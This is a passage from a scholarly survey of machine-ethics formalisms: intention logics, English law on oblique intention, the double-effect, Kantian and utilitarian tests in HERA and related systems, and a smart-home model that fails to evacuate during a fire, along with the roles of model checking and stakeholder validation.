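Logics of intention have a version of the same puzzle. Their rules for deriving some of an agent's attitudes from others can turn a foreseen side effect into an intended one. Rao and Georgeff use the example of a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts. A good logic should not imply that the patient intends to be in pain.

To see why it might, consider how these logics represent attitudes. They describe a set of possible worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, and another set that fit the agent's goals. The agent believes whatever is true in all the belief worlds and has as a goal whatever is true in all the goal worlds. Cohen and Levesque require every goal world to be a belief world too, which sounds reasonable, since people should not aim at what they think is impossible. But in every belief world a filling comes with pain,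 so the same holds in every goal world:

GOAL(filling) ∧ BEL(filling → pain) ⇒ GOAL(pain)

By the same reasoning, anyone who believes the sun will rise has the sunrise as a goal.

Cohen and Levesque try to keep side effects, such as the pain of a dental filling, out of the agent's intentions by defining an intention as a persistent goal, one that the agent keeps until it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. If a patient later stopped believing that fillings hurt, the goal of pain would disappear, so it need not be persistent. Rao and Georgeff object that this solution does not work for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt.

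Their own logic loosens the connection between the two sets of worlds. Each world is now a tree of possible futures. Every belief world must have a matching goal world that contains some of its branches, but there may be extra goal worlds that match no belief world. If the filling is painless in one of those, then pain is not true in all the goal worlds and is not a goal. Goals and intentions have the same relationship, so the following can all be true together:

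INTEND(filling) ∧ BEL(filling → pain) ∧ ¬INTEND(pain)

The patient can still plan around the pain, for example by bringing a strong painkiller.

The drawback is that an agent's goals may include a world the agent believes to be impossible. In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) acknowledge that this logic captures only a weak form of what Bratman called the asymmetry thesis. According to this thesis, it is irrational to intend to do something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without being sure one will. Cohen and Levesque's logic follows some aspects of the thesis more faithfully but does not solve every side-effect problem.

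Rao and Georgeff's solution also covers only side effects that follow from beliefs. Their agents still intend every logical truth and everything that follows logically from what they intend. A patient who intends the filling therefore intends that either the filling happens or a war breaks out. The intention relation avoids this because it has no rules for adding consequences to the list of intended ones, but for the same reason it cannot be used to detect that a modeller has left out a means.

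### Oblique intention in English law

English criminal law sometimes treats a foreseen side effect as intended. A person directly intends any result they act to bring about, however unlikely it seems. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 3 guidance on answering questions in the book*, which accompanies a law textbook, gives the example of Peter, who acts to kill Olive but thinks his plan will probably fail. If she dies, he intended her death. Oblique intention concerns results that were not the person's aim. The courts took decades to settle how certain such a result must seem before it can count as intended for murder.

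*Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a judgment of the House of Lords, then the highest court, reviews the earlier cases. In 1960 the court held that a man who drove off with a policeman clinging to his car had murdered him. It assumed that the driver had foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that rule in 1967, and from then on courts had to consider what the accused actually had in mind. A woman named Hyam later burned down a romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but each used a different standard: that death or serious injury was highly probable, that it was probable, or that there was a serious risk of it. Later decisions required more certainty.

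Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his conviction for murder with one for manslaughter. Under the rule it approved, a jury may find that such a defendant had the intention needed for murder only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this.

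Under the rule, a jury may not find intention unless both conditions hold, but lawyers disagree about whether it must find intention when they do. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, said the rule's effect was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". On the other reading, such foresight is only evidence of intention, and the jury can still find that there was none. Lord Steyn also noted that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

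The Woollin rule draws the line in a different place from double effect. A tactical bomber who is sure that civilians will die does not intend their deaths in Foot's strict sense, but he satisfies both conditions of the Woollin rule. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may not satisfy them, because that death was probably not a virtual certainty. Lord Steyn accepted this result, partly because a manslaughter conviction can still carry a life sentence.

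If a modeller built the rule into HERA by adding every virtually certain consequence to an action's list of intentions, the list would include every harmful side effect, because everything an action causes is certain in a model without probabilities. The bystander who pulls the lever would then count as intending the workman's death. No action that caused harm could meet the condition that the agent must not intend harm, so double effect would forbid the side effects it was meant to allow.

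## How intentions enter tests of acceptability

Under HERA's version of double effect, an action is acceptable only if it meets all five conditions. The conditions build on a semantics by Bentzen, in which one decides whether an action is acceptable by checking whether a formula is true in a model. In the table, "I c" means that consequence c is on the chosen action's list of intended consequences, "c ⇝ d" means that c is a but-for cause of d, and "→" means "if … then".

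| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | u(a) ≥ 0 | The action itself is good or indifferent |
| No bad aim | I c → u(c) ≥ 0, for every c | The action has no bad intended consequence |
| Good aim | I c ∧ u(c) > 0, for some c | The action has at least one good intended consequence |
| No harmful means | ¬(c ⇝ d ∧ u(c) < 0 ∧ u(d) > 0), for every c and d | No bad consequence causes a good one |
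| Net benefit | u(everything a caused) > 0 | The utilities of what the action caused add up to more than zero |

Of HERA's conditions, only the two about aims use the intention relation. The others depend on the action's own utility, the causal chain and the total utility. The net-benefit condition is much weaker than Mangan's requirement of a serious reason in proportion to the harm. An action that killed 99 people to save 100 would meet the net-benefit condition. HERA also has no equivalent of Walzer's demand that people reduce the harm where they can. It judges each action alone, so the existence of a less harmful way to do the same thing doesn't affect whether an action is acceptable.

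Dennis and Fisher restate the five conditions for their pairs of actions and consequences, but some of their formulas differ from the conditions. They allow neutral aims in their wording, but their formula requires every intended consequence to be good. Their formula on means rules out any bad consequence that causes either a good or a neutral one. Their smart home did not evacuate because of the condition on means. Their total includes every consequence that holds, even those the action didn't cause, so a benefit that would have occurred anyway can help an action pass.

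### The switch and the lie

In the switch case, the workman's death has a utility of −1 and the survival of the five has a utility of +5. Pulling the lever has no utility of its own, so the act is neutral. Its list of intentions, {pull, ¬five_die}, contains nothing bad and includes a good aim, the survival of the five. The test for a harmful means keeps the lever pulled but supposes that the workman survives. The trolley still leaves the main track and the five still live, so his death does not cause their survival. The total utility is −1 + 5 = 4, and pulling the lever is acceptable.

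This sum depends on counting the five *not* dying as something the action caused. HERA's printed definition of a direct consequence mentions only plain variables. Taken strictly, it would leave the workman's death as the only consequence in the sum, and the total of −1 would make the action unacceptable. Lindner and colleagues evidently mean to include negated variables, because they conclude that pulling the lever is acceptable.

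The care robot's lie has the same total. Mr Smith's false belief counts −1 and his health +5, the lie itself is neutral, and health is the only aim. But Mr Smith becomes healthy only if he believes the lie. His false belief is therefore a bad consequence that causes a good one, so the lie is unacceptable. A larger benefit would not make it acceptable, because the condition on means does not depend on the size of the harm or the good.

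A modeller who thinks lying is wrong in itself can put the −1 on the lie instead of the false belief. The lie then fails because the act is not neutral, but it passes the condition on means because nothing in the chain is bad any more. The verdict is the same, but users get a different explanation, because HERA's robot IMMANUEL explains its verdicts by naming the condition an action violates.

### Changing only the aim

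Suppose the bystander at the switch wants the workman dead. Lindner and colleagues do not consider this case. The following calculation adds it to theirs, keeping their definitions, mechanisms and utilities and changing only the list of intended consequences.

| Why the bystander pulls the lever | Intended consequences | Conditions failed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save the five | {pull, ¬five_die} | none | acceptable |
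| To kill the workman | {pull, one_dies} | no bad aim, good aim | unacceptable |
| For both reasons | {pull, ¬five_die, one_dies} | no bad aim | unacceptable |
| For no further reason | {pull} | good aim | unacceptable |

In every row the workman dies, the five live, the total is 4 and the death is not a means to anything good. The last row describes someone who fiddles idly with the lever. That person wishes nobody any harm, and four more people live than die, but HERA still classifies the action as impermissible because the person has no good aim.

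The condition on means, by contrast, doesn't use the list, so it can't distinguish between the two bomber pilots. In the model of the raid, the civilians' deaths weaken the enemy's resolve. If the modeller treats weaker resolve as good, perhaps because it shortens the war, then a bad consequence causes a good one. HERA then forbids the raid for both pilots, even though the tactical bomber aims only to destroy the factory.

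The modeller could give the loss of resolve a utility of zero. The tactical bomber then passes, provided destroying the factory does more good than the deaths do harm. The terror bomber fails, but only because he has no good aim, which is not the main objection to terror bombing. A better fix would forbid bad consequences that cause an *intended* good one. Under that rule the terror bomber fails because the deaths are the means to his aim, and the tactical bomber passes. The condition on means would then use the intention relation too.

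### Judging inaction

Lindner and colleagues give two different answers about whether the principle of double effect permits refraining from action. Their results table marks refraining as "not applicable" under the principle in all three dilemmas, and they explain that refraining has no direct consequences to judge. Later in the same discussion, they write that the principle permits refraining from pulling the lever and from telling the lie.

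A program that applied the five conditions literally would give a third answer. The list for refraining contains only refraining itself, which has a utility of zero, so there is no good aim. Refraining causes nothing, so the total is also zero, and the net-benefit condition requires a positive total. The program would therefore find it unacceptable for the care robot to keep quiet, as well as to lie to Mr Smith.

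"Not applicable" is the most sensible of the three answers, given that theologians developed double effect for actions with both good and bad effects. But a robot still has to choose what to do. If it treats "not applicable" as permission, it is always allowed to stand by, whatever happens to the people around it, and if it treats the answer as a prohibition, it can be left with no permitted action.

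Double effect can forbid every available action, even where inaction is not at issue. In one of the four models of the cake-or-death problem, cakes and deaths are both bad, and HERA forbids both baking and killing. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, distinguish principles that compare the available actions from those that assess each action separately. Double effect is of the second kind, so it may accept all the actions or none, whereas a principle that picks the best available action always accepts at least one.

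### Principles that ignore aims

HERA's utilitarian principle is comparative: an option is acceptable if no alternative has a higher total utility. The total includes everything that is true afterwards, whatever caused it. Pulling the lever scores 4 and leaving it alone scores −4 (+1 for the workman's survival and −5 for the five deaths). In the boat, throwing the biggest person overboard scores 2 and refraining scores −4. Lying to Mr Smith scores 4 and not lying scores −5, because his poor health counts against not lying.

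Under the Pareto principle, keeping the biggest person aboard the boat is unacceptable, but both options at the switch are acceptable because each is worse than the other for somebody. Lying to Mr Smith deprives him of a true belief, and telling him the truth makes him lose his health, so both of those options are acceptable too.

| Option | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
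| Pull the lever | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Leave the lever | unacceptable | acceptable | not applicable |
| Throw the man overboard | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Keep him aboard | unacceptable | unacceptable | not applicable |
| Lie to Mr Smith | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Do not lie | unacceptable | acceptable | not applicable |

Neither the utilitarian nor the Pareto principle uses the intention relation, so both judge it acceptable for all four bystanders, including the murderous one, to pull the lever. The relation doesn't explain any of the differences in this table. Double effect disagrees with the other two principles only about the lie, and it does so because of the causal chain. Every action in the three dilemmas except refraining has a good aim and no bad one, so a modeller needs an agent with worse motives to see the intention relation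 change a verdict.

### The Kantian test

Kant held that people must never treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen turn this into a test that doesn't use utilities. Their models specify the people involved, whether each action or consequence affects each person for better or worse, and the goals of each action. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.

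"Treated as a means" has two readings:

- On the narrow reading, the action or something it causes affects the person and is a but-for cause of one of the goals.
- On the broad reading, it is enough that the action or something it causes affects the person, whether or not this serves a goal.

On either reading, an action is acceptable if it treats everyone it uses as a means as an end too:

Means(p) → End(p), for every person p

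This is why Bob's gift of flowers fails the test unless Alice's happiness is among his goals, although the gift harms nobody. The gift would be acceptable under double effect whether or not he has that goal.

Lindner and Bentzen point out that the verdict in the switch case depends on which reading is used. If the goal is to save the five, the workman's death does not help achieve it, so on the narrow reading he is not a means and the bystander may pull the lever. On the broad reading he is a means because the action affects him, and the bystander may not pull the lever because no goal benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen think the narrow reading is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a "means", and the broad one closer to what some expect of Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller.

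The murderous bystander fails the test on both readings. Every event is by definition a but-for cause of itself, so the workman's death counts as a means to the goal of killing him. That goal harms him, so he is not treated as an end.

In some cases the test is more lenient than double effect. If Bob has his leg amputated to survive, the harm is a means, but the amputation is acceptable because the goal benefits him. In other cases the test is very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen note that a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among their goals, and that someone fighting off a murderer must aim at something good for the murderer, such as staying out of jail. Aquinas asked much less of defenders. The test is also easy to pass insincerely, because the passenger only has to enter the driver's earnings as a goal and the model cannot check whether the passenger cares about them.

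The test also has a problem with inaction. Bob has everything he needs and does nothing while Alice drowns. Because he does not use her for anything, his inaction passes the test on both readings. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that, among acceptable actions, an agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people, which in Bob's case means rescuing Alice.

### Intention as an operator in a logic

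Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* has no list of intended consequences. Its logic contains an operator

I(a, t, φ)

which means that agent a intends at time t that φ should be the case. There are similar operators for knowledge, belief and desire, and another for obligation. Since φ can be a complex formula, the logic can express aims that HERA's lists cannot, such as the peanut farmer's intention that Jones should die *if* she is allergic. It also states whose intention it is and when they have it.

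The program can prove that an agent has an intention. In the trolley examples, the modeller gives the agent an obligation to save the people on the main track. The agent knows its situation and believes that it has this obligation, so a rule of the logic yields the intention that none of those people should die. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive the obligation from something more basic, but they argue that stating it outright is closer to experiments in which researchers tell people to save the potential victims.

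| Condition | HERA | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | The action's utility is not negative | The program cannot prove that the agent ought not to do it |
| No bad aim | No listed consequence is bad | The program cannot prove that the agent intends a bad effect or the loss of a good one |
| Good aim | At least one listed consequence is good | The program can prove that the agent intends a good effect, and the benefit is large enough without the other good effects |
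| No harmful means | Forcing a bad consequence to be false never removes a good one | Removing the people and things involved in a bad effect never removes a later good effect |
| Net benefit | The total is more than zero | The total up to a chosen time is more than a chosen threshold |
| Unavoidable | (none) | The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state the last condition in words but leave it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

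An action passes the first two conditions if nothing in the program's background knowledge shows that it is forbidden or that the agent means harm. A good aim, however, must be proved, so an agent whose intentions are completely unknown fails the test.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's requirement of a good aim is also stricter than HERA's. A bystander might pull the lever because he enjoys the click it makes, which has a utility of +1. He passes in HERA because the click is a good aim and the total utility is 5, counting the survival of the five even though he doesn't care about their survival. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rule excludes this unintended benefit, leaving +1 for the click and −1 for the workman, which is not enough.

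Their test for a harmful means resembles Thomson's, in which we imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The program deletes every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still comes about. With the large man gone from the footbridge, nothing stops the trolley, so harming him is a means. HERA removes only one consequence, so its verdict on the footbridge case depends on whether the modeller wrote that the man's *death* saves the five or that his *body* does, whereas deleting the man removes both.

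This sometimes deletes too much. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition stops being intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. This seems to be a serious problem in medicine. Suppose a drug weakens a patient and later cures them. Without the patient there is no cure, so the program would apparently classify the weakness as a means to the cure and forbid the treatment.

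The net-benefit condition comes closer to traditional proportionality, because a modeller can set the threshold high. It also sums utilities over time, so a death counts at every moment from when it occurs until the chosen end point, and a harm after that point does not count. Choosing a later end point gives a stricter version of the principle.

Adding an intention operator to a logic reintroduces the side-effect problem. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that the rules by which possible-worlds logics extend an agent's intentions are indefensible even as idealisations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define their operators by rules of proof instead of possible worlds. Their agents know and believe everything that follows from what they know and believe, but the logic has no matching rule for intention, so a dental patient who believes that fillings hurt does not thereby intend the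 pain. Some rule for extending intentions still seems necessary, because the agent at the switch intends that *neither* of two people should die, while the condition on good aims applies to single effects.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on small versions of the switch and footbridge cases, with two people on the main track and one who could die in their place. Each death counted −1 and the threshold was 0.5. Turning the trolley met all the formal conditions, and pushing the third person failed only the condition on means. Simulating each case took roughly a second, and the checks took about another second in total.

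They also have an example that works like the murderous bystander. Two self-driving cars have the same utilities and the same choice between hitting a human and hitting a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both hit the dog, but only the car without that intention acts acceptably. They conclude that nobody can check a system for double effect without access to its intentions, and that a utility function is not a substitute. An inspector could ask a complete black box what it intends, but would have to trust the answer.

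The original version of double effect also deals poorly with self-sacrifice. It forbids someone from jumping in front of the trolley to save others, because they would be using their own death as a means. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) describes an augmented version that handles such cases.

### Logic programs

Some other implementations do not record intentions separately. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. The paper merges the conditions on aims and means, on the grounds that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. The merged condition handles the footbridge case correctly, but not the case of the murderous bystander. The workman's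 death leads to nothing good, so the program does not count it as a means and would permit the bystander to pull the lever.

Berreby and colleagues defend leaving intentions out by criticising an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. In that program, the description of the case labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional, so the programmer had already settled the moral question. The criticism applies partly to HERA, because a person has to enter the list of aims, but HERA computes whether a harm is a means.

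The 2017 framework by Berreby and colleagues applies several principles to a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments. The table shows the outcomes per 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Double effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | unacceptable | more die than recover |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | acceptable | more recover, and no cure depends on a death |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | unacceptable | 30 of the cures need organs from the patients who died |

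Act utilitarianism, which looks for the best overall result, accepts only Gamma. The framework's Kantian rule, unlike its version of double effect, uses a stated aim. Much like the broad reading of "means", it forbids an action that causes any event involving people unless that event is itself an aim. It rejects all three treatments because each one kills and the doctor aims only to cure. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that they handle intention only implicitly so far.

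Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, later replaced the fixed labels with a counterfactual test of whether the agent would still have reached the goal if the harm had not happened. They apply it to a bystander on a foggy day who believes that the side track is straight, and so that turning the trolley would save the five whether or not it hits the man on that track. His death is therefore a side effect, and turning the trolley is acceptable. When the fog lifts, the bystander sees that the track is a loop like Thomson's, where only the man's body can stop the trolley. The program then treats his death as a means and forbids turning the trolley.

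Saptawijaya and Pereira also implement the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for such loops. The doctrine distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur, and forbids only the first. A bystander may therefore turn the trolley onto the loop because it will hit the man already there. But if the loop is empty, both doctrines forbid pushing a man onto it, because the only purpose of the push is to put him in the trolley's way.

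## The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's smart home can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. In a fire at night it should do both, but it does neither. They found the fault while working on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA that researchers can verify. They published the example to argue that such systems need verification even after everyone affected has approved them.

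### Four options in a fire

The published model simplifies the one in the program, and it has no mechanism for one of its five consequences, danger in the house. Dennis, in the talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, showed an earlier version that includes the missing line: a fire makes the house dangerous. With that line added, the mechanisms are:

`lights_on := turn_on_lights`
`people_can_see := lights_on or daylight`
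`people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see`
`danger_in_house := fire`
`people_are_safe := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house`

The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. Dennis and Fisher list no other utilities, so the calculations below treat the rest as zero. The four options have the following outcomes when there is a fire at night.

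| Option | Lights on | People can see | People leave | People are safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Lights alone | yes | yes | no | no | −1 |
| Evacuation alone | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Both | yes | yes | yes | yes | 9 |

A utilitarian house would take both actions. To judge that option by double effect, the simplest choice is to merge the two actions' lists of intended consequences. The next table applies the five conditions. "Wording only" means that the option meets Dennis and Fisher's verbal description of a condition but not their formula, which is stricter about neutral consequences.

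| Condition | Neither | Lights alone | Evacuation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No bad aim | pass | fail | wording only | fail |
| Good aim | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| No harmful means | pass | wording only | pass | fail |
| Net benefit | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Every option fails at least two conditions. In the version of Juno that Dennis and colleagues describe, the program does nothing by default if it finds no acceptable action, so everyone stays in the burning house. Doing nothing also fails under double effect, and the program does it only because it is the default.

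### The harmful means and two other faults

Dennis and Fisher blame the principle's condition that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. Turning on the lights makes the lights come on, which lets people see, leave and reach safety. If the modeller keeps both actions but forces the lights off, nobody can see, leave or reach safety. The lights being on therefore causes a good consequence, but it has a negative value, so it breaks the condition. Even a value of −0.001 would block the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher say they had not fully grasped this condition when they built the model.

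The problem also arises outside emergencies. In the version from Dennis's talk, people being able to see is worth +2 in some contexts. Turning on a lamp for someone to read by would then have a total value of +1, but the condition on means would forbid it because the light, which is worth −1, causes the benefit of seeing.

The diagnosis is correct, but the table shows two further failures in the published example that Dennis and Fisher do not mention. The intention relation lists the lights being on as the aim of turning them on, and that aim has a utility of −1. The relation also contains no good aim, because people leaving the house has a utility of zero and their safety, which has a utility of +10, is not included.

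A fire at noon isolates the second fault, because the house can leave the lights off and avoid their negative utility. Attempting an evacuation then gets everyone out, does no harm and has a total utility of 10. It still fails because the only intended consequence is that people leave, and leaving has no positive utility. With the published figures, the house would therefore not evacuate at any hour. The full program may not have this second fault, since the published example is a simplification.

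### Testing the repairs

Dennis and Fisher say that the authors of the 2021 Juno paper could not agree on a satisfactory solution. The two of them were moving towards treating the consumption of resources as a downstream consequence of the lights being on. In the model, that means adding

`electricity_used := lights_on`

and moving the −1 to the new consequence. If the modeller now removes the electricity use and leaves the lights on, everyone still gets out, so the harm is a side effect and no longer a means.

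Two other repairs change only the intention relation. One lists safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation attempt, and the other deletes the pair for the lights. The table shows the results of all the combinations at night for the option of doing both, using the conditions as worded.

| Changes to the model | Conditions still failed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | no bad aim, good aim, no harmful means | unacceptable |
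| List safety | no bad aim, no harmful means | unacceptable |
| Delete the lights | good aim, no harmful means | unacceptable |
| Move the cost | good aim | unacceptable |
| List safety, delete the lights | no harmful means | unacceptable |
| Delete the lights, move the cost | good aim | unacceptable |
| List safety, move the cost | none | acceptable |
| All three | none | acceptable |

No single change is enough, including the one that Dennis and Fisher favour. The smallest repair that works moves the negative value away from the lights being on and lists safety as an aim. Deleting the lights from the relation as well is unnecessary, because having them on is then a neutral aim.

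Even all three changes together fail under the printed formula, which requires every intended consequence to have a utility above zero. People leaving the house is still on the list, and its utility is zero. A modeller who follows the formula has to replace leaving with safety, as well as moving the cost and deleting the lights. The strict inequality is probably a slip, but a programmer who copied it would still build a house that would not evacuate people. Lindner and colleagues allow intended consequences of zero utility, as do Bentzen and colleagues, whose co-authors included Dennis and Fisher.

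The successful repair also relies on merging the two lists. Dennis and Fisher state their conditions for a single action. If a program checked each action in the combined option separately, the evacuation attempt would now pass, but turning on the lights would still have no good aim. The modeller would have to pair the lights with safety too, which is reasonable because safety is the reason to turn them on in a fire.

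Moving the harm downstream is questionable because, physically, lights come on by drawing electricity. If a modeller put this into the mechanisms, the electricity use would be a cause of the light, and the −1 would again be a means to safety. The repair is easier to defend if the harm is one that really comes later, such as a higher bill or pollution from a power station.

The 2021 Juno paper had already described the disutility in two ways. One of its examples gives electricity consumption a utility of −1, while its case study mentions a small disutility for turning on the lights. If the modeller takes the second description literally and assigns the −1 to the act, the act is no longer neutral and fails the first condition. The same small use of electricity can therefore violate the condition on the act, the condition on means or neither, depending on which variable is assigned the −1.

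Another repair would change the utilities during an emergency, which Juno can already do. In the version of the example from Dennis's talk, which Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, showed again, leaving the house also has a utility of −1. That makes leaving a harmful means to safety, by day and by night, so moving the cost of the lights would not be enough. The 2021 case study avoids this by reducing the disutility of leaving to zero when there is a fire. A modeller could treat the lights in the same way. The drawback is that somebody has to think of every emergency in advance, and a house with an exception for fires might still refuse to turn on the lights during a gas leak or a flood. (With a gas leak, of course, it might be right to refuse.)

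The disutility of leaving is useful when there is no fire. Suppose the modeller lists safety, moves the disutility of the lights and sets the utility of leaving to zero at all times. An evacuation without a fire then meets all five conditions as worded. People would have been safe anyway, but their safety still adds 10 to Dennis and Fisher's total. Setting the utility of leaving to −1 when there is no fire blocks the evacuation, because the house would then have a bad aim. HERA's total also blocks it, because the evacuation did not cause anyone's safety.

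### What model checking adds

These faults are easy to find by hand once someone thinks of trying a fire at night, but model checking doesn't depend on anyone thinking of that case. Ordinary testing runs the system on selected cases, while a model checker is a program that takes a description of all the ways a system can behave and checks whether a logical property holds in every one. If the property fails, the model checker can return a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that violates it.

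Dennis and colleagues used this method on a house with the same two actions and a third, turning on a games console. The model checker varied the circumstances, such as whether it was night, whether there was a fire and whether the children were noisy, and followed every sequence of changes between them. The property was

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

where "□" means "always", "◇" means "eventually", "B" means that the house believes something and "D" means that it has attempted an action. In words, whenever the house believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The model checker proved this automatically for a utilitarian house and a Kantian one.

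The Kantian proof relies partly on the utilitarian rule. Kant's test only rules out options, so on a quiet evening it gives the house no more reason to turn on the lights than to evacuate. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the options the Kantian one allowed, and the proof applies to the two reasoners combined.

The property is also weak because it requires only an attempt. A house that tried to evacuate people with the lights off would satisfy it even if nobody got out. The word "eventually" sets no deadline either. A stricter property would require people to have left within a certain number of steps.

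Dennis and colleagues do not report a proof for double effect. A check of the model Dennis and Fisher printed would fail, and could return the night-time fire as a counterexample. In it, the house believes there is a fire, finds no acceptable action and does nothing, repeatedly, for as long as the fire burns. A fire at noon would be another counterexample, and an especially informative one, because the lights play no part in it and it would help the modeller find the missing aim.

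The choice of property matters because the program was working correctly. It applied double effect to the model it had, and a proof that it did so would have succeeded. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish checking that a program implements its ethical theory correctly from checking that people have given it the right ethical rules. Engineers call these verification and validation.

Researchers verified an earlier robot controller that ranked two or three possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The model checker tried every combination of rankings and confirmed that the controller chose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis adds in *Evaluating Machine Ethics* that the controller was certain to choose some task only if the rankings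 were transitive. If A is safer than B, B safer than C and C safer than A, no task is safest. Verification could not show that Asimov's laws were the right ones to use.

Dennis and Fisher illustrate validation with an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The designers first decided what it ought to do in a particular situation, then varied which landing sites were available. The model checker confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if there was no empty field. "If there is a fire, evacuate" is a property of the same kind. It is difficult to know which situations to include, and Dennis notes that the research area has few standard examples and no standard properties that an ethical system should have.

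Proving a property, even a well-chosen one, shows only that it holds in the model. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must not manipulate people. If the model of the situation classifies emotional pressure as harmless, a program can reason without error and still choose to manipulate someone. In the smart home, suppose a modeller forgets that fires are dangerous and sets `danger_in_house` permanently to false. A model checker could then prove that people are always safe, even during a fire. A utilitarian house would also not evacuate, because doing nothing would score 10 and a successful night-time evacuation only 9. Checking the property about attempting an evacuation would expose this mistake, because that property refers to the fire and does not depend on how the model defines safety.

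### Why approval by stakeholders would miss the fault

People sometimes argue that systems like HERA need no further verification because their values are written out. In this view, the people affected can read the utilities and rules and confirm that they agree with them. If the program follows those rules, it is "correct by construction".

The smart home is a good counterexample because a stakeholder could approve each of its assumptions separately. Electricity has a cost, safety matters much more, and people need light to find their way out. Many people would also agree, in general terms, that nobody should use harm as a means to a good end. To foresee the refusal to evacuate, the stakeholder would have to combine these assumptions, follow the causal chain from the switch to the street and notice that the −1 falls on one of its links.

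Experts did not notice it either. Dennis and Fisher did not anticipate the problem with the lights, even though they had worked on the 2018 poster by Bentzen and colleagues, whose Christmas example had the same structure. In that example, double effect required the house to leave the video game off, because a harm to the child was the means of keeping the child quiet. Bentzen and colleagues had also proposed model checking as a way to find out whether a model fits people's intuitions.

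Dennis and Fisher suggest that translating the mechanisms into ordinary language could make approval easier, but they doubt that it would have exposed the problem. Their doubts are supported by an experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 people checked formal rules for robots playing capture the flag. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or could not be satisfied. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. Whether the rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees made no significant difference.

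The pattern of mistakes is more worrying than the average because participants tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about those that allowed the robots to lose, which a check is supposed to catch. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. The experiment concerned rules for movement, not ethical models, and only 13 participants had much familiarity with formal methods, so the figures may not transfer directly. Still, a stakeholder who reads the smart home's model has a similar task, and would have to spot a bad result that nobody has pointed out.

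Model checking does not remove this difficulty, because people still have to write and understand the property. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a tool checks a property exactly as written, even if its author meant something else. A stakeholder who reads "D(evacuate)" as "everyone gets out" would trust the 2021 proof more than is justified.

It is probably better to ask people about behaviour. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from the observation that users who cannot write a formal rule may still be able to judge whether a particular run of a system is acceptable. Its method generates many candidate rules and eliminates those that conflict with the user's answers. The paper's worked example uses a simulated user, so it is weaker evidence about real people. Still, stakeholders would not need to understand but-for causes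 to object to a house that does nothing during a fire. They would need to see that case, which a model checker could find if someone used it to check whether the house always evacuates its occupants.

Dennis and Fisher expect some systems to learn their users' values over time, so the rules in use a year later may not be the ones stakeholders approved. They suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever its rules change, and alert someone if a user's preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

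## When a harmful means counts as intended

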